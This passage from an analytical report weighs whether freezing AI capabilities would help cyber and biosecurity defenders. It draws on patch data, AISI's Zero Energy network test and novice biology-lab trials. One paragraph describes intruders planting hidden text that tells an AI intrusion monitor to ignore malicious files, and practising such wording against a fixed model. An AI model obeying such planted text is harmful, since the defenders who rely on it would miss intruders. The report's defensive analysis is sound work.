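Amazon nevertheless recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the public release, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker thinks a few skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently, but public evidence doesn't show which. If they found the flaws themselves, the case is an example of the overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries that Garfinkel and Dafoe expected. If they stole the details, it shows a risk of telling many companies in advance.

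Attackers then tried many times to exploit the PHP flaw, but almost never succeeded. On October 22, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reported that dozens of experts also knew of no successful attempts. Most public exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. Ordinary servers stopped them with a standard protection that randomizes where a program keeps things in memory.

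These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because companies use "exploitation" to mean different things. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel told Greig that some reports concerned targeted attacks, probably by governments, while others merely counted mass attempts with exploits that do not work. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on the firm's sensors by October 28, of which two succeeded, or about one in 100,000. Both successes came from a single address, and the earlier one happened six and a half days after the flaws became public. GreyNoise's figures begin on October 21, so they cannot confirm or contradict Amazon's earlier date.

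Few attacks were reported at first partly because victims had not yet been found. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Dream made public on about October 29. The attacker had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24, when experts were still saying that no attack had worked. Dream thinks the attacker was Chinese, partly because of the language and tools involved. From a list of about 19,000 firewalls visible from the internet, the attacker chose 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and got into a tenth of them. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only left a way to return later. The attacker went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization linked to the US government.

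Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, confirmed that attackers had hit a small number of its customers (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) also reports an attack on a European government body, where attackers obtained password data and there were signs of AI agents at work. But *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, as of October 30, no attack had compromised a site running WordPress, the most widely used website software.

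Amazon was probably right that somebody had a head start, but mass break-ins had not followed, as the officials said. Skilled attackers needed two or three days after the public release to adapt an exploit to one kind of device, and less skilled ones had not managed it on ordinary websites. Early distribution of the fix and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws both helped, but nobody has separated the two effects. Exploitation may become easier. VulnCheck had already found a way past the memory protection by October 23, and Hutchins warned that attackers could be keeping lists of unpatched servers to use once a reliable exploit appeared. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same route, so even owners who had patched promptly in October had more work to do.

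### How quickly do people install fixes?

A day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on vulnerable versions and about one million on fixed ones. By that count, only about 2% had the fix, even though the flaw was headline news that week. The true share was probably higher, because Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing the version number that scanners detect. Arghire's later figure of 22.6 million potentially affected systems may come from a different method, so the apparent fall of almost half in eight days is unreliable.

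Installation can go much faster. *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, from the cloud-security firm Wiz, covers an attack on WordPress itself, also in 2026. When the flaws became public, 25% of the organizations using WordPress in Wiz's data had a vulnerable server facing the internet. Within 24 hours, that fell to 10%. The share with any vulnerable copy fell only from 60% to 50%, which suggests that administrators dealt with the exposed servers first. WordPress can also update itself, whereas PHP often comes as part of an operating system or another product, whose maker has to pass the fix on. Organizations that pay a cloud-security firm are also probably more careful than most.

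Even in the Wiz figures, a tenth of organizations were still exposed after a day, and working exploits for those flaws appeared almost immediately. A fast average does not protect organizations that patch slowly, and attackers can reach all of them with cheap automated attacks.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. The share that actually patches within two weeks is probably lower, since some firms don't follow their policies, and even two weeks would have been too slow for the PaperCut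 flaw.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to be fairly rational. Attackers needed skilled people at most stages, and there were far more weak companies than people able to attack them, so a small firm with little worth stealing could expect to be left alone. AI removes that protection by making each additional attack cheap. The PaperCut victims resemble these small firms. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 compromised systems, and the attacker took over one American high school's network seven minutes after getting in. GreyNoise cautions that schools may be prominent among the victims simply because so many of them use PaperCut.

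A freeze would weaken another of Murphy and Stone's arguments. They expect AI to keep shortening the time it takes to produce an exploit, so that slow firms would have to become faster than today's best defenders to stay safe. If models stopped improving, the speed they need would rise much less. A firm that reached the standard of a good defender in 2026 might then be able to stay there, although attacks would still get cheaper.

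Companies tend to spend far more on security after an attack, according to Murphy and Stone, so trailing firms might catch up once they start getting hurt. But many would improve only after a break-in. They also bear only part of the harm, since some of it falls on customers whose data leaks or pupils whose school closes. A freeze lasting several years would give firms time to learn from break-ins, but it would not make them pay for the harm they cause others.

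### Devices that nobody can patch

Some machines never get patched. The security analyst Sanabria pointed out during the PHP2Shell scare that PHP also runs the settings pages of 12-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and many office appliances. Owners of these devices have to wait for the manufacturer to include the PHP Foundation's fix in an update, which won't happen if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product or gone out of business.

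The owner can then replace the device or isolate it so that strangers can't reach it. Sanabria considered most of these devices low risk as long as they were not exposed to untrusted networks, and advised patching public websites first. Isolation is therefore the cheaper remedy, but it works only if the owner knows the device exists and nobody gets into the network some other way. Firewalls and public web servers can't be isolated like this because they have to face the internet to work. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Greig that owners should urgently replace devices that run the vulnerable software and no longer receive updates.

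An AI model can help owners find forgotten devices, but it cannot produce a fix for an abandoned router that accepts only its maker's updates. Once someone has written a dependable exploit for that type of router, it keeps working on each one until the owner throws it away.

### How many attacks use AI?

In September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. But by November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency blamed tools originally built for security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC named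 Artex as the tool receiving most attention.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is fairly reassuring about defense. Attackers were not using any new weaknesses, and AI tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Other investigations support this view. Cisco's research group, Talos, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used AI at many stages of its intrusions but got in through flaws that were already public.

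This evidence calls for caution because an agency sees only the attacks that victims notice and report, which are likely to be the cruder ones. The Palo Alto campaign shows that a careful attacker can go unreported for days. Even if good practice would prevent nearly all of the reported attacks, the British survey suggests that most businesses don't follow it. Investigators usually infer AI use from software and files that attackers leave behind, which show that the attackers had AI tools but seldom how much difference the tools made.

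Wider adoption of models that already existed explains the rise at least as well as the release of new open models does. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 was released on August 28, which fits the second explanation. But the PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and Dream found DeepSeek and Kimi in the firewall campaign, along with an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If wider adoption is the cause, attacks would keep rising for some time after a freeze, as more criminals learned to use the models they had.

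The NCSC sounded more alarmed on December 1, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that the unrelenting progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organization. This is compatible with its November advice, which describes attacks using the tools criminals have now. A freeze would keep that advice valid for longer, though criminals would still have to catch up with the last frontier models.

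### Which delays would a freeze shorten?

A freeze would do little to shorten the delay that software makers control most directly, the time between publishing a fix and releasing it to users. Mozilla and Google moved to weekly updates while models were still advancing, and they could change their policies at any time to keep fixes private until release.

A freeze in AI capability would help most with the backlog of patches waiting for administrators to test them. While models keep improving, patches arrive faster than many teams can handle. As an invented example, suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 20 urgent patches a month, but 50 arrive. After six months the backlog is 180. If a freeze lets software makers work through the old flaws that AI can find, and arrivals drop to 15 a month, the hospital clears five a month from its backlog and needs three years to finish. If it also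 hires someone who can handle another ten a month, it needs one year. A freeze and more staff are worth more together, because without the freeze the same hire would only slow the backlog's growth from 30 patches a month to 20.

A freeze would also preserve one delay for attackers. If the last open-weight models could not turn a fix for Chrome into a working exploit, attackers without expert staff could not do so either until somebody found a better way to use those models. This delay protects only software that is already hard to attack, so it would not have protected PaperCut's customers.

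The remaining delays depend mainly on money and people. Administrators need time to test patches, factories and hospitals have to interrupt work to restart machines, and owners have to pay to replace unsupported devices. Software projects also need people to write the patches. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time employee, and Whittaker notes that bug reports to the foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed and calls for urgent investment. A freeze would give that investment time to take effect, but a trailing-edge firm that spent nothing during a five-year freeze would end it with the same unpatched servers and face cheaper attacks.

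## Can the same models detect intrusions and replace weak code?

When a patch comes too late or never comes, current models can still help a defender detect the intruder in time to remove them, or replace the software with a version that cannot contain that kind of flaw.

### Several chances to catch an intruder

Breaking into one computer rarely gives an attacker what they want. They usually have to map the network, steal a password, move to other machines, gain administrator access and copy the data out. Each step can leave a trace, such as a login at an odd hour or an unfamiliar program, and the defender needs to catch only one step.

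If defenders have an independent chance d of detecting each step of an attack, an attacker completes k steps undetected with probability (1 − d)^k. The simulated attack that AISI gave GLM-5.2 had 32 steps. If d is 5%, an attacker would complete 32 steps undetected 19% of the time, compared with 60% for ten steps. If d is 10%, those figures fall to 3% and 35%.

The steps of a real attack are not independent, because an attacker who switches off the monitoring software or logs in with a real employee's password may escape notice from then on. The alarm also has to come early enough. The PaperCut attacker took over some networks within minutes, so a team that read its alarms the next morning would have been too late.

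Existing defenses have a mixed record. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models without outside help in July. But The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes test break-ins by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, at two critical infrastructure organizations. The testers gained control of both organizations' domains, the systems that manage accounts across a network, though one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

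### Why automated responses are risky

Intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one ordinary event in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms. A language model could read the records around each alarm, as a human analyst would. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept the nine real ones, the staff would have about 19 alarms a day to review.

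Companies' own use of AI is adding to the number of security alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. If software automatically cut off the computer behind every such alert, it would interrupt about 16 harmless activities for each real threat. That is worthwhile only if stopping a real threat prevents more than 16 times the harm that a needless interruption causes, which is probably true for one employee's laptop but may not be for a hospital's patient records.

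Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers' problems are mostly technical. An exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from. Defenders often get no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. According to Martin, Chismon also stressed that defenders act on live systems. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

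The NCSC post suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarizing threat reports, and judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The agency is also planning a national defense system called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that Cyber Shield's attacking and defending agents would find weaknesses and deal with them without necessarily needing a human. That is still an ambition. Chismon says nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

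A capability freeze would help with part of this problem. A company could let a model recommend actions for a year, compare its recommendations with what the staff decided, and then let it act alone on the kinds of cases it had handled well. This is harder while new models keep arriving, because a record of the old model's mistakes is a less reliable guide to the mistakes the next one will make.

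Attackers would benefit from a fixed target too. A model that looks for intruders has to read emails, file names and activity records, and an intruder can write some of those. Rescorla warns that a model's behavior can't be trusted whenever it reads material from a third party, and that nobody yet knows how to remove this risk entirely. An intruder might hide text in a suspicious program's files that tells the model to ignore the program. In a freeze, criminals could practice against a copy of the same model until they found wording that worked. Rescorla says the usual precaution is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. A company might let it disconnect a laptop but not delete records or create administrator accounts.

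### Fifteen-minute contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared offense and defense by having the same model play both sides in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents at once, one to break into the opponent's machine and one to protect the team's own. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams scored points for capturing hidden files and keeping their services running.

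With two teams in each of 23 matches, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: patching at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: patching a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: the same, with no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

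Defenders were well ahead by the loosest measure, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.019). But a patch is of limited use if it breaks the website or leaves another way in. The difference from the attackers' 13 successes was no longer statistically significant when Balassone and colleagues counted a defense as successful only if services kept working, or only if it also prevented any intrusion.

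That does not show that the two sides were equal, because a sample of 46 is too small to rule out a sizable difference. The sample also contains less information than its size suggests, because the two teams in a match faced the same kind of machine. The strictest measure is also harsh on defenders, since it counts a machine that nobody broke into as a failure if the defender patched nothing. Attackers did not break into 33 of the 46 machines, but the defender had patched a flaw and kept everything running on only seven of those.

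The rules favored each side in some ways. Defenders had full administrative access from the start and knew an attack was coming, while attackers got only a network address. But defenders had no time to prepare, whereas a real company would expect to have defenses in place before an attack. Both sides had only fifteen minutes. Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither team captured anything, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

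Claude Sonnet 4 is also far weaker than the models of December 2026, so the contest is a poor guide to what would happen if AI progress stopped now. It remains useful for showing that anyone who repeats it with newer models will have to count broken services as well as patched flaws.

The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and their paper urges defenders to adopt such software. The company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports another trial of AI defenders. The company's small model, which customers can run on their own computers, protected hidden files as well as a frontier model did. It finished initially hardening a network in three to five minutes, while the frontier model took four to 15. The company was testing its own product, but if other tests confirm these results, some defensive work depends more on speed and discipline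 than on having the best model, and organizations could do that work cheaply after a freeze.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

In November 2026, AISI tested much stronger models on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one did not.

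The network had separate sections for ordinary business, management and research. Its protections included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watched each machine for suspicious programs. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

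| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

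In AISI's test, the monitoring software could block activity automatically, but no person or AI system read its alarms, investigated or removed the models from the network. The test therefore measured how well a hardened network resists attack when nobody responds, while a well-defended company also relies on people or AI systems to respond.

A setup error also gave the models a better start than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. That removed a stage at which the defenses might have stopped them, so the perfect score does not show that they could have broken in from outside.

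Zorz lists further limits. AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one that shields login secrets, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. The network was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most companies depend heavily on cloud services. It also had no real users or forgotten old equipment, both of which would probably have made an attacker's job easier. AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

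The test ran with the models' safeguards off, so it is less relevant to customers who use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI but more relevant to a freeze, in which a similar open-weight model would eventually reach people who can remove its safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. If open-weight models still trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, a comparable one would appear between about March and June 2027.

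As an invented example, suppose a security team had been defending the network, with a 10% chance of catching and removing the intruder in each hour of an attack. GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, would have finished undisturbed about 1% of the time, its successor, at 15.4 hours, about 20%, and the fastest run about 57%. Speed is therefore a large part of what makes a newer model dangerous to a defended company. A freeze would stop new models from shortening attacks, but faster chips and better tools could still make the last model quicker.

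Even at a 20% success rate, the attacker would spend at most about $850 on computing per success, which is trivial for a criminal who wants a ransom. Detection protects the company that catches the intruder, but attackers can still afford to try the next company.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Programs written in C and C++, which include most operating systems and browsers, manage the computer's memory directly. A small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data the program should never touch. In 2014, for example, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software many websites used. A visitor could send a short message, state that it was much longer, and ask the server to repeat it. The server didn't check the stated length, so it also sent back whatever came next in its memory, sometimes including passwords.

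A memory-safe language prevents this kind of mistake. Java and Python check each access while the program runs. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, rejects code that could misuse memory. Because much of the checking happens before the program runs, the finished program is about as fast as one written in C.

Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to memory mistakes. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language could therefore remove most of its dangerous flaws, including ones that neither side has found. In the earlier model, if both sides find 90% of the flaws, cutting a program's flaws from ten to three lowers the attacker's chance of holding a zero-day from 61% to 25%. In a big program, cutting the flaws from 100 to 30 only lowers that chance from nearly 100% to 94%. Rewriting also leaves mistakes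 in logic, such as a missing permission check, and doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords.

Defenders can get much of the benefit by using memory-safe languages for new code only. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors made up 24% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019, although it had left most of the old code in place. Old flaws were gradually found and fixed, and the new code added few memory errors. This approach reduces the inflow of new flaws, which would otherwise continue throughout a freeze.

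Translating old code is the more ambitious option. DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate it to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer. An AI agent can translate one part of a program, run the compiler, give the old and new versions the same inputs, and correct any difference in behavior. Translation suits automation far better than intrusion detection does, because the compiler and the old program provide the clear signal that Chismon says defenders usually lack.

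Those checks still miss things. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler cannot verify. A literal translation from C may contain so much unsafe code that little protection remains. A new version can also pass every test but fail on an input that nobody thought to test, much as models wrote patches that passed their tests but left the flaw open. Attackers can also search the new version for mistakes that the translation introduced.

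### What more spending could buy

Unchanged models could do much more of this work if defenders paid for it. Rehearsing attacks is the clearest case. At the median cost in AISI's test, a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of its network every week for about $8,700 a year, then close each route the model found. The security team would also learn which alarms a real attack sets off. But the company would need OpenAI's permission to use the model this way, and someone to make the repairs.

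Having a model read all of a company's records costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. At that price, reading a large company's records would cost about $840,000 a year if they came to a billion tokens a day. If ordinary software first picked out the most suspicious 1%, the cost would fall to about $8,400 a year. Cheaper computing during a freeze would let defenders have the model read a larger share, and they would probably catch intruders the filter missed.

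Computing might be the smallest expense in translation. A million lines of code is very roughly ten million tokens. If an agent had to process the whole program a hundred times while translating and testing it, that would cost about $2,300 at the same price. A human who read 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year would need more than three years to review the result. The developers could skip most of that review and trust the tests, but then nobody would fully understand the program they had to maintain.

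Defenders can start by rewriting only the parts of a program that handle data from strangers, such as the code that opens images or decodes messages. These parts are often a small share of the code, and attackers can reach them first. Reviewers would then have thousands of lines to read instead of millions. Unlike a patch for one flaw, the rewrite would still protect against memory errors if the freeze ended and attackers got a better model.

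## How much do existing models help someone make a biological weapon?

Defenders cannot patch the human body as they can software, so the offense-defense balance in biology depends heavily on how many people could mount an attack and whether AI increases that number. Researchers measure AI's contribution as uplift, which is how much more someone achieves with AI than with the other resources available, usually the internet.

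### Where AI can help

An attacker has to know what to do, get the materials, carry out the laboratory work and release the agent. Bengio and colleagues write that AI can assist with several of these stages, but that some of the hardest parts are physical.

| Stage | What AI can contribute | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding, combining and explaining published science faster than a web search | Wrong answers that a novice cannot recognize |
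| Materials | General planning | Getting equipment and regulated materials |
| Laboratory skill | Advice during the work, including by voice and video | Practice, judgment and time |
| Release | General planning | Carrying it out; there is almost no public evidence on AI's effect |

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, but in biology it mostly advises a person, so its effect depends on the stage at which that person would otherwise fail. Suppose an attacker has to succeed at every stage, and AI helps only with knowledge. If half of all attackers would have got the knowledge right using the internet, perfect advice can at most double the overall chance of success. If only one in ten would have, it could raise that chance tenfold.

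### Answering questions

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used only the 107 questions that need no images, says that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge and not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

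In the first half of 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on this test's questions from their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026) and written by an organizer of a later laboratory trial. Until then, a company could cite a model's poor scores as evidence that the model was safe. A high score is much harder to interpret, because an expert who writes a precise question and spots a bad answer may get far more from a model than a beginner would.

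Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices directly, though only on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that the multiplier obscures how low the scores were, about 5% without AI and 17% with it. This is a fair objection to claims that AI made novices competent, but a weaker one to estimates of how many more of them would get a given step right.

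In earlier studies, people planned an attack on paper. A 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as an early baseline.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, and even a study that comes close may break national laws or the treaty against biological weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025.

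The organizers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

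| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The AI group did no better on the main measure, and both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted. But there were only nine successes in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI.

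They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The estimate for finishing all three core tasks was 1.3. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. So mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little but probably did not make them several times as likely to succeed.

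An attacker could face easier or harder conditions than the participants did. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and having to obtain these might stop many people. But the organizers also cut participants off from outside help, barred them from studying at home and gave them only eight weeks.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

Many biologists explain results like these by tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find difficult to write down. If that is the main barrier, a model that only produces text will not remove it, however much information it provides. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

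*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks and finds another cause of failure. The first analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor laboratory technique look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and only 29 ended up using an approach that could have worked. Many of the others had followed incorrect advice from a model on a step that required no manual skill. Among the 29, the success rate in the lab was 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

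Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial may understate how much newer models would help. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had used a workable approach and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. It also covers only one of the three tasks.

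*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean two very different kinds of skill. One is routine technique, which takes days to learn with supervision and weeks without, and the other is diagnosing failures that no manual covers, which takes years to learn. According to the paper, the simplest routes to misuse require only routine technique, so inexperience is an unreliable safeguard.

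The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be difficult because a mentor normally teaches it. But hardly anyone completed the full sequence in eight weeks. Each routine skill may be easy to pick up, but a novice still has to notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Models are improving at that kind of judgment, at least when someone can describe the problem accurately.

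### Models newer than the trial

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so most evidence on the models a freeze would preserve comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. "CB-2" concerns new weapons, and whether a model could replace or greatly speed up rare experts.

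In mid-2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second. It called the second judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic made the same two judgments about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR, who examined the Mythos 5.1 decision, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent assessments.

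Anthropic's first classification and the trial address different questions, so they need not conflict. A company that treats a model as dangerous is taking a precaution. In 2025, for example, OpenAI activated its biological safeguards for GPT-5 Thinking without definitive evidence that they were needed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risk. The models are also newer than those in the trial. Anthropic's threshold covers people with some technical background, whereas the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

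AI may make the most difference for that group in the middle, which is also the group researchers know least about. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how well biologists with doctoral-level training could plan a catastrophic scenario on paper. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The trial had just 33 participants, and even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic also disclosed real cases in September, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five in which scientists, not amateurs, had used Claude for research with possible weapons uses.

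More reassuringly, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

The public can currently use the strongest models only with safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. After a freeze, this arrangement would work only until someone published an equally capable open-weight model. In biology, that could take more or less time than the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking.

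### Biological design tools

The AI systems involved include biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools are models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and they predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. Unlike chatbots, which mainly help people who lack knowledge, design tools mainly help people who already have it, because somebody must know what to ask for and then test the designs, many of which fail.

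Most of these tools are already publicly available. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Webster and colleagues, which found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both risky and freely available. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

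In one striking result, a model generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, thinks that people have overstated this result. The researchers had trained the model further on closely related viruses and then prompted it with the beginning of a known one. Eukaryote compares this to teaching a model a famous poem, giving it the first line and being impressed by the poem it writes. On this reading, the model produced variations on viruses that already worked in nature, which is far from designing a human pathogen to order. Eukaryote would still like the research to stop.

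A freeze might not cover these tools. They generally need much less computing power than a frontier chatbot, so an agreement that limits the largest models could still allow them to improve. Developers are also connecting chatbots to these tools so that users can operate them by describing a goal in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools for novices to use.

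### More help from an unchanged model

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models. The novices weren't getting all they could from the AI, and better instructions could close some of that gap without a new model. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. According to METR's post, outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

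Practice alone may help less than this suggests. Participants in the trial who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures to it, did no better at growing cells. Some of them may have used it more because they were stuck, but the result is still a reason not to assume that familiarity leads to skill.

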